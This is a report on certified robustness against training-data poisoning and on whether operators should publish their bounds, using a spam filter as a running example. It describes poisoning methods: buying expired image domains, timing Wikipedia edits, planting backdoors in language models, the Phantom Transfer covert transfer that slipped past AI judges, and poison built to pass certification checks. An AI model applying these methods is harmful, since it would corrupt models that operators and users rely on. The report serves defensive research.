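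Bier also assumes that the attacker's chance of success falls smoothly as the defender spends more, with the first dollar reducing it the most. That assumption doesn't hold for a fully informed poisoner with 40 examples, who succeeds if the threshold is 40 and fails if it is 41. Bier explains that secrecy can be better when protection comes in indivisible units. Air marshals are the standard example, since there are too few for every flight and they protect more flights if nobody knows which ones they are on. Similarly, an operator who has time to check only some of the sources of her training mail should not reveal which ones she checks.

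In Bier's model, a strong defense doesn't make a target more attractive to the attacker, though she notes that it does for some computer hackers. A certificate might attract people who want to prove it wrong. They can't do so within the certified budget unless the proof or the code contains a mistake, but they can still cause trouble by exceeding that budget.

### What the operator knows and the attacker does not

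The assumption that matters most for publication is that the defender has no private information about her defences. An operator who has computed radii does have such information, because she knows far more than outsiders do about which predictions are fragile. In *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium*, Zhuang and Bier (2011) studied whether a defender should disclose correct information, false information or none. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) extend this work to repeated attacks in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*. They summarise its finding that a defender without private information should always disclose the truth, but one with private information can sometimes do strictly better by hiding or misrepresenting her defences.

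In a model by Robert Powell, only the defender knows how vulnerable each target is. She divides her protection without regard to vulnerability so that the attacker can't infer the weak points from how she divides it. Of these models, Powell's is the closest to the case of a defender who holds a list of radii for single inputs, and it supports keeping the list private.

There is still a case for openness as long as the attacker loses something when an attack fails. In *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security*, Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues (2015) show that a defender gains nothing by revealing information in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because the attacker can ignore the information and do as well as before. In other games, a defender can gain a great deal by revealing part of the truth.

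Their example is a wildlife reserve where a ranger can guard one pasture a day. Two rhinos graze separately, either on the two lowland pastures or on the two mountain pastures, and only the ranger knows which. A poacher gains 2 if she reaches an unguarded rhino, loses 1 if the ranger catches her next to one and loses 0.5 if she finds no rhino. The rhinos spend 52 days in every 100 in the lowlands, and the ranger always guards a pasture with a rhino. If the ranger reveals nothing, the poacher's best choice is to go to the lowlands every day. Her expected gain is only 0.02 a day, but she kills a rhino on about 26 days in 100.

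Now suppose the ranger announces "lowlands" on 4 of the 52 lowland days and says nothing on the other 96 days. On the silent days the rhinos are equally likely to be in either place, so the poacher's expected gain from going out is zero. If she stays at home on those days, she hunts on only four days and kills a rhino on about two of them.

The money an attacker spends on failed poison doesn't go to the operator, so poisoning isn't zero-sum. The published radius of 60 deterred the first attacker in the decision model because poison cost him money. If it had been free, he would have placed 70 examples regardless of the published radius.

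### What attackers can read into silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed why a seller may be unable to keep a product's quality secret. Their argument also applies to operators who want attackers to believe that their filters are strong. If four operators have filters with certified radii of 60, 40, 20 and 0, and none of them publishes, attackers will assume that each filter has the average radius of 30. The operator with 60 publishes because her filter looks weaker than it is. The average among the other three is now 20, so the operator with 40 has a reason to publish, and then so does the operator with 20. Attackers can then infer that the one operator who stays silent has a radius of 0.

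The argument requires publication to be free, the published figure to be verifiable, and the audience to know that the silent party has a figure to publish. Poisoning certificates meet none of these conditions today. Computing one may require training hundreds of models, outsiders can't check the result without the training data, and few operators seem to have one. If a mail provider publishes nothing, an attacker will probably conclude that it hasn't computed a certificate. If certificates became a routine part of product documentation, attackers would start to take silence as a sign of weakness, and operators with poor results would find it harder to keep them private.

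Secrecy can also signal that a defender is strong, as Zhuang and colleagues found in a two-period example. The attacker believes there is a 90% chance that the defender is weak and a 10% chance that she is strong. The target is worth 20 to him, and an attack succeeds one time in three against a weak defender and one time in five against a strong one. His expected winnings are therefore 6.67 against a weak defender and 4 against a strong one, before subtracting the cost of the attack. If that cost is 4, he gains only by attacking a weak defender. At that cost, the strong defender conceals her first-period investment, although secrecy costs her 1 and disclosure is free. The attacker still attacks her in the first period, but her secrecy shows him that she is strong, so he does not attack her in the second.

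Silence works as a signal only as long as weak defenders don't copy it. When an attack costs 6, the weak defender stays silent too a third of the time, so the attacker can no longer be sure which kind of defender he is facing. He always attacks when an attack costs 2 and never attacks when it costs 8, and in both cases neither kind of defender stays silent.

A filter operator would find it hard to signal strength by staying silent, because silence requires no sacrifice and almost every other operator is silent too. The results for different attack costs apply more directly to poisoning. Disclosure can influence only attackers for whom attacking is slightly better or worse than not attacking, and there are fewer of them when poisoning is cheap.

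### What poison costs in practice

Poisoning data on the open web can be very cheap. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, with a caption or label for each image. Anyone who trains on one of these datasets has to download the images, often years after the list was compiled. By then some of the domains have expired. An attacker can buy them and serve any images, but can't change the captions.

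Carlini and colleagues checked which domains hosting the datasets' images had expired and were for sale, and what they cost. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images, at 0.15 cents each. For $1,000, he could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were generally easier to poison. The attacker needs no inside knowledge, because the list of image addresses is public.

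The second attack requires no purchase. Many developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which copy the articles in a predictable order. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an attacker who can predict when the snapshot will reach an article can edit it just before. The edit then stays in the snapshot even after editors remove it from the site.

Earlier studies had found that poisoning 0.01% of an uncurated dataset, or 0.001% for some attacks, can be enough to plant a backdoor or change a chosen prediction. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote. Later experiments planted backdoors in language models with about 250 poisoned documents.

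As a share of the training set, certified budgets are about as large as what an attacker can change for $1,000. Levine and Feizi's best budgets for their voting method are 0.018% of the training images on CIFAR-10 and 0.85% on MNIST. But those benchmarks are small, and the absolute numbers differ much more. Certifying a prediction against 40,000 changed images would require at least 80,000 models, even if they all voted the same way. Each model would train on about 5,000 of LAION's 400 million images.

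A published bound also deters attackers less when poisoned examples are cheaper. In the decision model, a radius of 60 deterred the first attacker when each example cost 1. At half that price, his expected gain is $50 - 35 = 15$, so he attacks. If he could place 100 examples instead of 70, he would attack at either price and always succeed, whatever the operator published. An operator who can raise the price has less need of the bound as a deterrent. If each example cost 3, for instance because of a strict limit on contributions per account, the first attacker wouldn't attack even a filter he knew nothing about.

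### Counting months instead of messages

A bound on the number of poisoned examples may not protect anyone for long if an attacker can always post more. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, by Wang and Feizi, makes this objection to the standard threat model, noting that a defence may tolerate poisoning in only 0.1% of the dataset and that one person can pose as many users. The paper proposes measuring an attack by time instead, because even an attacker with many accounts can't backdate posts.

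"Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning" defines a threat model in which every example has a birth date, the time at which it became available for collection. Earliness is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. Both count the first and last months in full. If collection ends in December and the attacker is active from August to October, the earliness is five months and the duration is three. While active, the attacker may insert or remove any number of examples. The central assumption is that he can't set birth dates directly, though he can choose when to post an example, or block someone else's and resubmit it later.

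Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, takes a vote among models trained on data from different periods. Suppose the spam filter's operator trains a new model each month on that month's mail and lets the latest 24 models vote. On the bank notice, 17 vote "legitimate" and 7 "spam", and ties go to "legitimate". An attack that began in the last five months can affect only the five newest models. At worst it switches five votes and produces a tie at 12 each, so the notice still gets through, however many messages the attacker sent.

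The guarantee against short attacks depends on how much data each model uses. If each model is trained on one month of mail, a three-month attack affects three models. If each is trained on the last three months, the same attack affects five, because the training data for the later models still includes some of the poison. In general, an attack lasting $\tau$ months affects up to $\tau + n - 1$ models when each uses $n$ months of data.

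The test used 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017. Models had to assign each headline to one of 41 categories after training only on headlines from earlier months. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54% of the time, and a vote of 24 monthly models was only slightly less accurate. For a sizeable share of the headlines, the vote's prediction was provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months before data collection ended, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Operators who already retrain every month need little extra training, because they can keep the old models and include them in the vote.

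Suppose the operator publishes a bound in months, announcing that the notice is safe from attacks that began in the last five months. The attacker learns that he has to start at least six months ahead, however many accounts he buys. A contractor who wants a rival's bid blocked next week doesn't have that much time. A patient attacker could still attack, but he would have to keep sending poison for months without anyone noticing, and Wang and Feizi expect the longer campaign to give detection methods more data.

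A temporal certificate depends on correct birth dates. An edit to Wikipedia just before a snapshot carries its true date and affects only the newest models, so the certificate handles it well. An image on a repurchased domain is harder to handle. If the operator takes its date from the original list, an image that the attacker uploaded yesterday may count as several years old and be used to train one of the oldest models. By buying many domains, he could reach every model in the vote within a day. The operator could use the download date instead, but then all the images she downloads this month would have the same birth date, and there would be no older models to outvote the new one.

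## What defenders and users gain, and how a bound can mislead them

So far, this report has treated the reader of a published bound as an attacker. Operators, their customers and other researchers also read it. The case for publishing depends on what these readers can do with the bound that they couldn't do without it.

### Why a defender wants a proven number

The main argument for certificates has three premises:

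1. Tests against known attacks put no limit on the damage an unknown attack can do.
2. Anyone who trains a model on strangers' data has to decide how much of it to accept.
3. Nobody can make that decision well without knowing how much poison the model withstands.

If all three hold, responsible use of the model requires a proven figure.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends the point about tests for test-time attacks. (ℓp stands for a family of ways to measure how much an attacker has changed an input.) Developers who attack their own model get only an upper bound on its robustness, and a better attack can lower that bound at any time. Stronger attacks on the film reviews showed the same for poisoning within a year.

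Some operators can avoid strangers' data altogether, but the operator of a spam filter can't, because the filter learns from what its users report. Gosch and colleagues consider an intermediate case, in which models learn from a small set of examples that someone has checked and a much larger set that nobody has. The operators of these models still have to decide how many examples to check.

The claim that nobody can decide well without a figure is the weakest of the three. An operator without a certificate can still cap contributions per account, test each new filter on trusted mail and return to the old one if something looks wrong. A loose certificate could even lead her to a worse decision. If her filter withstands 100 poisoned messages but she can prove only 12, she may needlessly reject useful data. Unlike these precautions, though, a certificate gives her an amount of unchecked data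 she can accept without guessing what attackers will try next.

### Eleven defences without a guarantee

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantom Transfer* that a good test result can mean little. They gave a language model about 52,000 everyday prompts, asked for short answers and secretly instructed it to love a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed detectable affection for it. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as "A software intermediary" in response to "Explain what an API is".

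Other models trained on these answers nevertheless picked up the affection. The researchers asked them 50 variations of "Name your favourite…" and counted how often they named the target. Models trained on clean answers almost never did. For GPT-4.1, the results after three of the defences were:

| Defence | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 10% of the answers at random (control) | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
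| Delete what an AI judge flags, having been told how the attack works | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% |
| Have another model rewrite every answer | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% |

Word-frequency filters and AI judges found at most 6% of the poisoned answers, and they flagged clean answers about as often. Yet the same two kinds of filter had removed every poisoned example from a standard backdoor dataset, so an operator who tested her filters there would have measured perfect detection and learned nothing about this attack. The most successful of the study's 11 defences, a classifier trained on real samples of the poison, stopped the Stalin attack but not the other three.

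These results support the claim that tests don't bound unknown attacks, but they don't show that a certificate would have helped. In the main experiments every training example was poisoned, and a voting certificate can't cover an attacker whose data reach every model in the vote. The attack also depended on the share of poison in the data, not on the number of poisoned examples, so it seems to need a large share. Someone who buys a whole dataset from one supplier has to rely on other protections. Draganov and colleagues recommend tracking where data come from and auditing the trained model. In their own audits, direct questions exposed the ordinary attack in every evaluation, but they also raised false alarms in 30% of evaluations of a clean model and worked much less well when the affection appeared only after a trigger.

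A certificate is more useful when the data come from many separate people, most of them honest.

### From messages to accounts

A radius counts messages, but an operator usually decides how much to trust accounts. She can convert one into the other by limiting contributions. If she accepts at most $m$ messages from each account, a prediction with certified radius $r$ survives

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{r}{m} \right\rfloor$$

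hostile accounts. For the bank notice, with its radius of 30 insertions or deletions, this gives:

| Messages accepted per account | Hostile accounts survived | Hostile accounts survived if users can rewrite old messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |

The last column is lower because a rewritten message counts as two changes.

The limit on messages per account has to apply to the whole training set. An operator who accepts five messages per account each month and trains on a year of mail is accepting 60 per account, and the bank notice is then not certified against even one hostile account. The result also covers a number of accounts, not a number of people, so if new accounts are cheap, one spammer can open seven as easily as six.

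The same conversion works for a whole filter. Suppose its certified accuracy is 64% at a budget of 12 messages and 50% at a budget of 20. With a limit of four messages per account, the filter is provably right on 64% of test messages when three accounts are hostile, and on 50% when five are. To extend the guarantee to ten hostile accounts at the 50% level, the operator has to reduce the limit to two, which also excludes messages from honest users.

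She can avoid much of this problem by changing how she divides the data. The filter currently hashes each message separately to assign it to a part, so a hostile account with five messages can affect five models. If she hashes the account's name instead, all its messages land in one part and can switch only one vote. A radius of 30 then covers 30 hostile accounts, however many messages each one sends. She would have to recompute the votes because the small models would train on different mail. A few very active accounts could also make some parts much larger than others.

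An attacker can do the same arithmetic with a published radius and limit. He learns that six accounts are too few, but not how many are enough.

### Choosing a design

Certificates can also help developers choose between models before anyone attacks them. According to the certificates in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, ordinary fine-tuning on example answers is substantially more secure than direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Fine-tuning only part of the model makes the defence faster to run but weakens its guarantees.

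Gosch and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of this kind, using a method they call QPCert. Their attacker can change the features of some nodes in a graph, by at most a distance $\delta$ per node, but can't change labels or links. In a citation network, a node's features are the numbers that represent a paper's abstract.

Like the exact certificates for flipped labels, QPCert treats a very wide network as a support vector machine and replaces training with the conditions its solution must satisfy. Flipping a label leaves the similarities between nodes as they were, but changing features alters them. QPCert therefore first computes the lowest and highest value that each similarity could take, $Q^L_{ti}$ and $Q^U_{ti}$. Let $y_i$ be the label of labelled node $i$, $\alpha_i$ the weight that training gives it, and $s$ the sign of the original prediction for node $t$. A solver then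 computes

$$\min \; s\sum_i y_i Z_{ti} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha_i Q^L_{ti} \le Z_{ti} \le \alpha_i Q^U_{ti},$$

together with the conditions for training. Here $Z_{ti}$ stands for the product of a weight and a similarity. If the minimum is above zero, no permitted change of features can flip the prediction.

The bound can be pessimistic because the solver picks each similarity separately from its range. But one set of features determines all the similarities, and there may be no set that pushes them all to their worst values. Like the certificates for flipped labels, QPCert is practical only when few nodes have labels. Gosch and colleagues tested it on two-class networks of machine learning papers and Wikipedia articles, with 20 labelled nodes in each, which left 1,215 and 4,640 nodes for the model to classify.

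In the harshest test, the attacker could shift the features of all 20 labelled nodes. If the shifts were unlimited, no method could certify any prediction. With the shifts limited to $\delta$, QPCert certified many predictions, and every graph network had higher certified accuracy than a plain neural network that doesn't use the links. When the attacker could change only unlabelled nodes, the plain network was unaffected because it isn't trained on them. Nearly all the graph networks still had higher certified accuracy than the plain network for small and medium shifts, up to about 0.1 on the network of papers.

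On synthetic graphs, more links between nodes raised certified accuracy against shifts below 0.05 but greatly lowered it against large shifts. A developer who expects only subtle tampering would therefore choose a denser graph than one who expects crude tampering. Graph networks that add up the features of neighbouring nodes had the lowest certified accuracy of all the graph networks in every setting.

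QPCert's bounds are nearly exact for small shifts but looser for larger ones, so one network may have a higher certified accuracy than another only because its bounds are tighter. Gosch and colleagues suspect this of the simplest graph network they tested, for which their limits on the similarities are provably as tight as possible. A comparison is conclusive only if one network's certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under a real attack.

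### Which of these gains need publication

An operator can use the bounds for her own filter to set a limit per account, compare designs and look for fragile predictions without sharing them with anyone. She needs the method and the code, and she benefits from other people's benchmark results. Researchers learn mostly from benchmarks, as they did with graph networks.

The argument from trustworthy use therefore supports computing certificates more strongly than publishing them. The operator decides how much unchecked mail to accept. Her customers decide how far to rely on the filter, and for that they need information that only she has. A bank that wants its notices to reach people could reasonably ask every mail provider for certified accuracy at a stated number of hostile accounts. But it would have to take the answers on trust, because customers can't verify a published certificate without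 the training data.

Customers rarely need the radius of each message. Mangal and colleagues describe systems that try to certify every input and, when they can't, refuse to answer or call in a person. A mail filter could work like this, sending uncertified messages to a moderator without displaying any radius. A spammer who noticed that his test messages went to a moderator would still learn that their radii were below the operator's threshold, but he would learn much less than from a list of radii.

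Independent scrutiny is the gain that most clearly depends on openness. An operator may never find a mistake in her own proof or units, but researchers can correct a published method for everyone who uses it. They need the method, the code and perhaps one model to try it on, but not the bounds for every filter in daily use.

### Attacks the certificate doesn't cover

A valid bound can still mislead people about how safe they are, most often because the attacker does something the threat model leaves out. In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues point out that a test-time certificate depends on how it measures distance. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 colour values that run from 0 to 1, has a certified radius of 0.73 in straight-line distance. If an attacker changes every value by the same amount, the total distance is about 55 times that amount, so changing each value by about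 0.013 is enough to leave the certified region. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, this is between three and four steps, which people would hardly notice. Rotating an image slightly can also move it far outside the region.

Counting messages avoids this problem, because a bound on insertions covers messages with any content. But QPCert doesn't cover changes to links, and in a network of product reviews a spammer can create links by reviewing more products. Certificates for fine-tuning also don't cover the data that someone else used to build the original model. If all 220 small models start from the same downloaded model, poison in that model reaches all of them, so counting their votes gives no protection.

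Threat models can also assume too strong an attacker. QPCert assumes that the attacker may control every unverified node. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the bound far too pessimistic when most of the data are unverified and the attacker controls only a small part. An operator who took such a bound literally could reject usable data.

Mangal and colleagues answer the objection that real attackers don't stay within a mathematical limit. They reply that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement, and that researchers have extended the same techniques to rotations by limiting the angle. A broader guarantee, covering every change that people would consider harmless, may be impossible because nobody can define "harmless" precisely enough for a proof. If a second model judges which changes are harmless, an attacker can fool both models. This reply explains why researchers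 prove narrow guarantees, but a customer who sees the word "certified" may still assume that it covers everything.

### One training run

Training uses random starting values and shuffles the data, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. Many poisoning certificates compare the operator's model with the models she would have trained from the same seed on different data. Without a fixed seed, votes could change for reasons unrelated to poison, so the count of switched votes would not reliably measure the poison's effect.

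The result then holds for that seed only. Suppose the operator retrains her 220 models on the same mail with a new seed, and the vote on the bank notice changes from 140–80 to 131–89. The radius falls from 30 to 21, so if she published 30, that figure is now wrong for the filter her customers use. Publishing the lowest radius from ten seeds would be more cautious, but an eleventh seed could still give a lower one. The only reliable remedy is to recompute the bound after each training run, which for a voting method means counting the new votes.

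Other certificates hold only with high probability, including QPCert for real networks and any method that estimates a vote from random samples. Mangal and colleagues mention a public ranking that requires at least 99.9% confidence. At that level, up to ten of every 10,000 certificates could be expected to be false. These errors would have little effect on an average, but they are serious for anyone who relies on one of the false certificates.

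### Certified and wrong

A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the certificate shows only that poisoning within the certified radius won't change it. A filter that labels every message "legitimate" regardless of its training data has an unlimited radius on every message. Certified accuracy can reveal this problem because it counts only correct predictions, but an operator can compute it only on test messages whose true labels she knows. When a new message arrives with a radius of 30, she doesn't know whether its predicted label is correct.

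Ghiasi and colleagues exploited this with the Shadow Attack, a test-time attack on image models. It adds smooth shading that hardly affects the balance of colours, so people overlook the change even though it is larger than in most attacks. The attack adjusts the shading until almost all noisy copies of the image get the same wrong label, which gives that label a large certified radius.

The average radii at different noise levels were:

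| Dataset | Noise level | Original images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, attacked images had larger radii on average, but this isn't true of ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. To save computing time, the researchers tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. Even the lower radii are large enough to look reassuring. An operator who treated a large radius as a sign that nobody had tampered with an image would have accepted most of these attacked images.

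Each certificate correctly guaranteed that small changes to the attacked image would not change its label, but the attacker had already made a large change.

Poisoning can produce the same effect. Suppose an attacker gets 100 messages into the spam filter's training data, and each switches a different model's vote on the bank notice from "legitimate" to "spam". The vote changes from 140–80 for "legitimate" to 180–40 for "spam". If ties go to "legitimate", the wrong verdict has a certified radius of 69, more than twice that of the right one. Anyone comparing the two radii would think the poisoned filter was safer.

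The operator can still use the radius to interpret a verdict of "spam". If an attacker inserted at most 69 messages, deleting them would recover the clean training data, and the certificate guarantees that the verdict would stay the same. So either a filter trained on clean data would have given the same verdict, or someone inserted at least 70 messages. The operator has to judge from other evidence which is more likely. The limit on messages per account means that inserting 70 would take a minimum number of hostile accounts, which she could look for.

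### Poison that targets the certificate

An attacker can also weaken the guarantees without changing the predictions. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* describes an attack that makes changes too small to see in training images, and keeps their labels correct, so that the trained model has smaller test-time radii for one class. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average radius for that class fell by more than 30%. The attack worked against three training methods designed to produce large radii, and poison made for one method also worked against models trained with another.

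Certificates computed after this attack are still valid, but they are weaker than they would have been without it, and the operator may not notice. If ten classes have equal radii and one radius shrinks by 30%, the average falls by only 3%. An operator who publishes only the average could easily attribute that drop to chance. The word "certified" also needs a qualifier, because a model with excellent guarantees against altered inputs may have none against altered training data, and poisoning can weaken the guarantees it does have.

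*Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) studied an attacker who knows exactly which checks he has to pass. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a coordinator. Here, 175 of 500 participants were hostile, and the coordinator picked five at random in each round. The coordinator's method of combining updates tolerated up to two hostile participants, but three or more would be picked in nearly a quarter of the rounds.

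When that happened, the attackers sent in a model with a hidden weakness. Its training misled the standard attack, so it looked robust to anyone who didn't know the trick. On MNIST, it kept 95% accuracy under that attack, while an honestly trained model kept 92%. The coordinator's certificates exposed it. On 1,000 digits she had set aside, the honest model had a certified accuracy of 91% against small changes, and the tampered model had 0%. This is the clearest example among these studies of a certificate correcting an ordinary test that ranked two models in the wrong order.

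The attackers then tried to pass the certificate check too. They knew which digits the coordinator used, so they trained the tampered model to be certifiably robust on those digits and weak on all others. This partly worked against a coordinator who checked only certified accuracy for small changes. The model passed and remained vulnerable to large changes, but it had become robust to small ones. A stricter check, which also measured how far the model was from being certified against large changes, was much harder to pass. The attack stalled at 500 digits after 72 hours of computing, and on CIFAR-10 it never produced a working model. Matching more of the coordinator's digits also gradually weakened the attack, because it made the model more robust on all the other digits.

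Zizzo and colleagues gave their attackers perfect knowledge to test the worst case. The most useful part of that knowledge was the list of digits, which an operator doesn't need to publish. She can release her certified accuracy and keep the test messages private, or draw new ones for each training run.

### Does certification make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". Their main reason is that a certificate exists for attacked and clean inputs alike, so a user can't use it to tell whether her input was attacked. They consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable information she gets. A radius is also hard to interpret without context, since a region of radius 2 around an image might contain every other image in the dataset or none. Practitioners comparing methods also have few figures on what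 each would cost to run.

Cullen and colleagues expect these problems to do harm because of how researchers present certificates. An operator who hears the word "guarantee" may decide that she needs no other protection. They anticipate the reply that partial protection is better than none, and answer that the harm from a false sense of security could outweigh the protection a certificate adds. They cite no study of people who relied on certificates and neglected other precautions. Their nearest comparison is with differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals, where guarantees can become advertising. The danger is plausible, but so few operators use certificates that nobody has been able to measure it.

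Two years earlier, Mangal and colleagues had admitted that companies rarely use certified defences and deploy vulnerable models anyway. They still think certification is worth pursuing, because it is the only way out of a cycle in which somebody eventually breaks each new defence. They also consider it most useful when developers build it into training. Certifying an ordinary model afterwards can take five minutes per input, even for a small network.

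Their main result is a proof that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Let $V(F, D)$ be the share of inputs from a population $D$ that model $F$ classifies correctly and with a certificate. For every altered population $D'$ that an attacker can create within the certified limit,

$$V(F, D) \le \mathrm{Acc}(F, D'),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is ordinary accuracy. The proof needs one assumption, that inputs from different classes are far enough apart for a permitted change never to alter the true answer.

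Even this assumption is unnecessary for poisoning without a trigger, because the attacker changes the training mail and not the bank notice, so the right answer for the notice stays the same. The operator still has to allow for the limited size of her test. If 640 of 1,000 randomly chosen messages are correct and certified, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives 95% confidence that the true share is at least 60%. This holds for future mail only if it resembles the test mail, and spammers have a strong incentive to make it different.

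Both groups can be right, because Mangal and colleagues' result concerns many inputs whose true labels someone has checked, while Cullen and colleagues' warning concerns one input whose true label nobody knows. A customer deciding whether to rely on a filter therefore has good reason to ask for its certified accuracy and the threat model and training run it applies to. The radius of a single message is a much weaker reason to trust that message, and it is also the figure an attacker choosing a target would most want.

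## How security research norms apply to certified bounds

Security researchers have argued for decades about when to publish facts that attackers could use. Certification researchers draw on that debate to defend publishing a bound or an attack. But the debate was about software flaws, and certified bounds differ from them in ways that change the argument.

### Three ways to handle a software flaw

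Suppose a researcher finds a programming error that lets anyone read other people's mail. Under non-disclosure, she keeps it to herself or tells only the vendor, the company that makes the software. Attackers have to find the error on their own, but the vendor feels little pressure to fix it and users don't know they are at risk. Under full disclosure, she publishes the details at once. Users can protect themselves, for instance by switching the program off, and the vendor has to act. But attackers also know what to exploit before a patch (a corrected version) is ready.

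Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the vendor first and the public after an agreed delay. The CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for security reports, normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not there is a patch. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days and, if the vendor releases a patch in that time, another 30 for users to install it. Without a deadline, a vendor might never fix the flaw.

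Disclosure seems to make vendors release patches sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched secret and public flaws. At any given moment, a vendor who had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public.

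Disclosure also attracts attackers. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched download records from 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited a flaw before it was disclosed. They found 18 such flaws, which were attacked for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of 100,000 at most, from a very low base.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) found that security flaws published in full by their discoverers were attacked sooner, and on more of the potential targets, than flaws reported through limited channels. The total volume of attacks was about the same. This was not a controlled experiment, and discoverers who choose full disclosure may find different kinds of flaws.

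Publishing a software flaw therefore starts a race between attackers and defenders. Defenders can win only if someone can write a patch and users install it.

### When disclosure helps defenders

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) asks why open-source programmers favour openness while the military favours secrecy. He answers by comparing how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Open-source programmers assume that attackers learn little from published code, while designers and users learn what to repair. The military assumes that the enemy would learn a great deal from its plans and that no outsider would improve them.

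Swire also explains that the value of hiding a defence depends on how well it stops a first attack, how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each, how freely they share what they learn, and whether the defender can change the defence before the next attack. A pit covered with leaves may stop the first intruder, but the leaves are useless once he climbs out and tells everyone where the pit is. Software attackers can try thousands of attacks on their own copy of a program, so hiding its weaknesses rarely works for long.

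Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against simply adopting the conclusions of the debate over disclosing software flaws. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, whether publication brings more people to work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution would be to spread. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders because one patch can repair millions of identical copies. AI research may offer nothing comparable. For example, if someone publishes a better way to generate deceptive messages, no patch can fix the weakness, because it is in the people who read them.

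### Asking the same questions about a bound

Every filter that learns from strangers can tolerate only a limited amount of poison, so the bank notice's certified radius of 30 isn't evidence of a mistake in the filter. The operator can often raise the true threshold, though perhaps only up to the limit proposed in the lethal dose conjecture, and doing so usually lowers accuracy or excludes honest users' messages.

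The operator may be able to raise the published figure without changing the filter. For flipped labels, switching to Rosenfeld and colleagues' slower calculation could roughly double her bound, but her filter would be exactly as hard to poison as before. Software flaws have no equivalent, because a better description of a flaw doesn't remove it.

Only the operator can retrain the filter. If it runs on her own servers, the new model is easier to distribute than a software patch because all her users get it at once, but if people have downloaded the model, old copies stay in use. An operator may retrain a spam filter within days, but the developer of a large language model is unlikely to repeat months of training just because one bound looks low.

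Defenders also have more time to respond to poisoning than to a software flaw. An attacker can exploit the flaw in copies already in use, so each day without a patch leaves users exposed. A poisoner has to wait for the next training run, so the operator can tighten her limits before then, though she still has to deal with any poison already in her data.

It is harder to say whether attackers could find the radius anyway. Anyone with a copy of a program can look for its flaws, but outsiders can rarely compute the radius in the bank notice unless the operator shows the vote counts. By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, this difficulty favours secrecy.

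Most of Swire's factors favour openness. Hiding the radius does not stop the first attack, because a spammer can send as much poison as he can without knowing the radius. Spammers attack often, see which messages get through and can tell each other what worked. After several training runs they may know how much poison is enough, which they could not have learned from the radius.

How much a defender gains by keeping the certified radius secret depends on the attacker. Bulk spammers get many attempts, so they can soon estimate the radius by trial and error. A contractor who wants a rival's bid blocked next week may get only one attempt, which is too few to estimate it.

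The answers also vary with what someone publishes:

| What someone publishes | What defenders can do | Who has to act | Could attackers get it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in mail software | Install a patch | The vendor, then every user | Often, by studying the program |
| A certification method and its code | Compute their own bounds | Any operator | Yes, with enough expertise |
| Benchmark results | Choose a stronger design | Any operator | Yes, from public data |
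| Radii for a filter in use | Retrain it or accept less data | That filter's operator | Only with her data or vote counts |
| The worst-case training set for that filter | Check the listed examples before retraining | That filter's operator | Only with her data, and only for a very small model |

The worst-case training set is the most dangerous item, but it also comes closest to having a patch. If it flips 31 labels, the operator can check those labels by hand. The attacker would then have to find another set, which may do almost as much damage.

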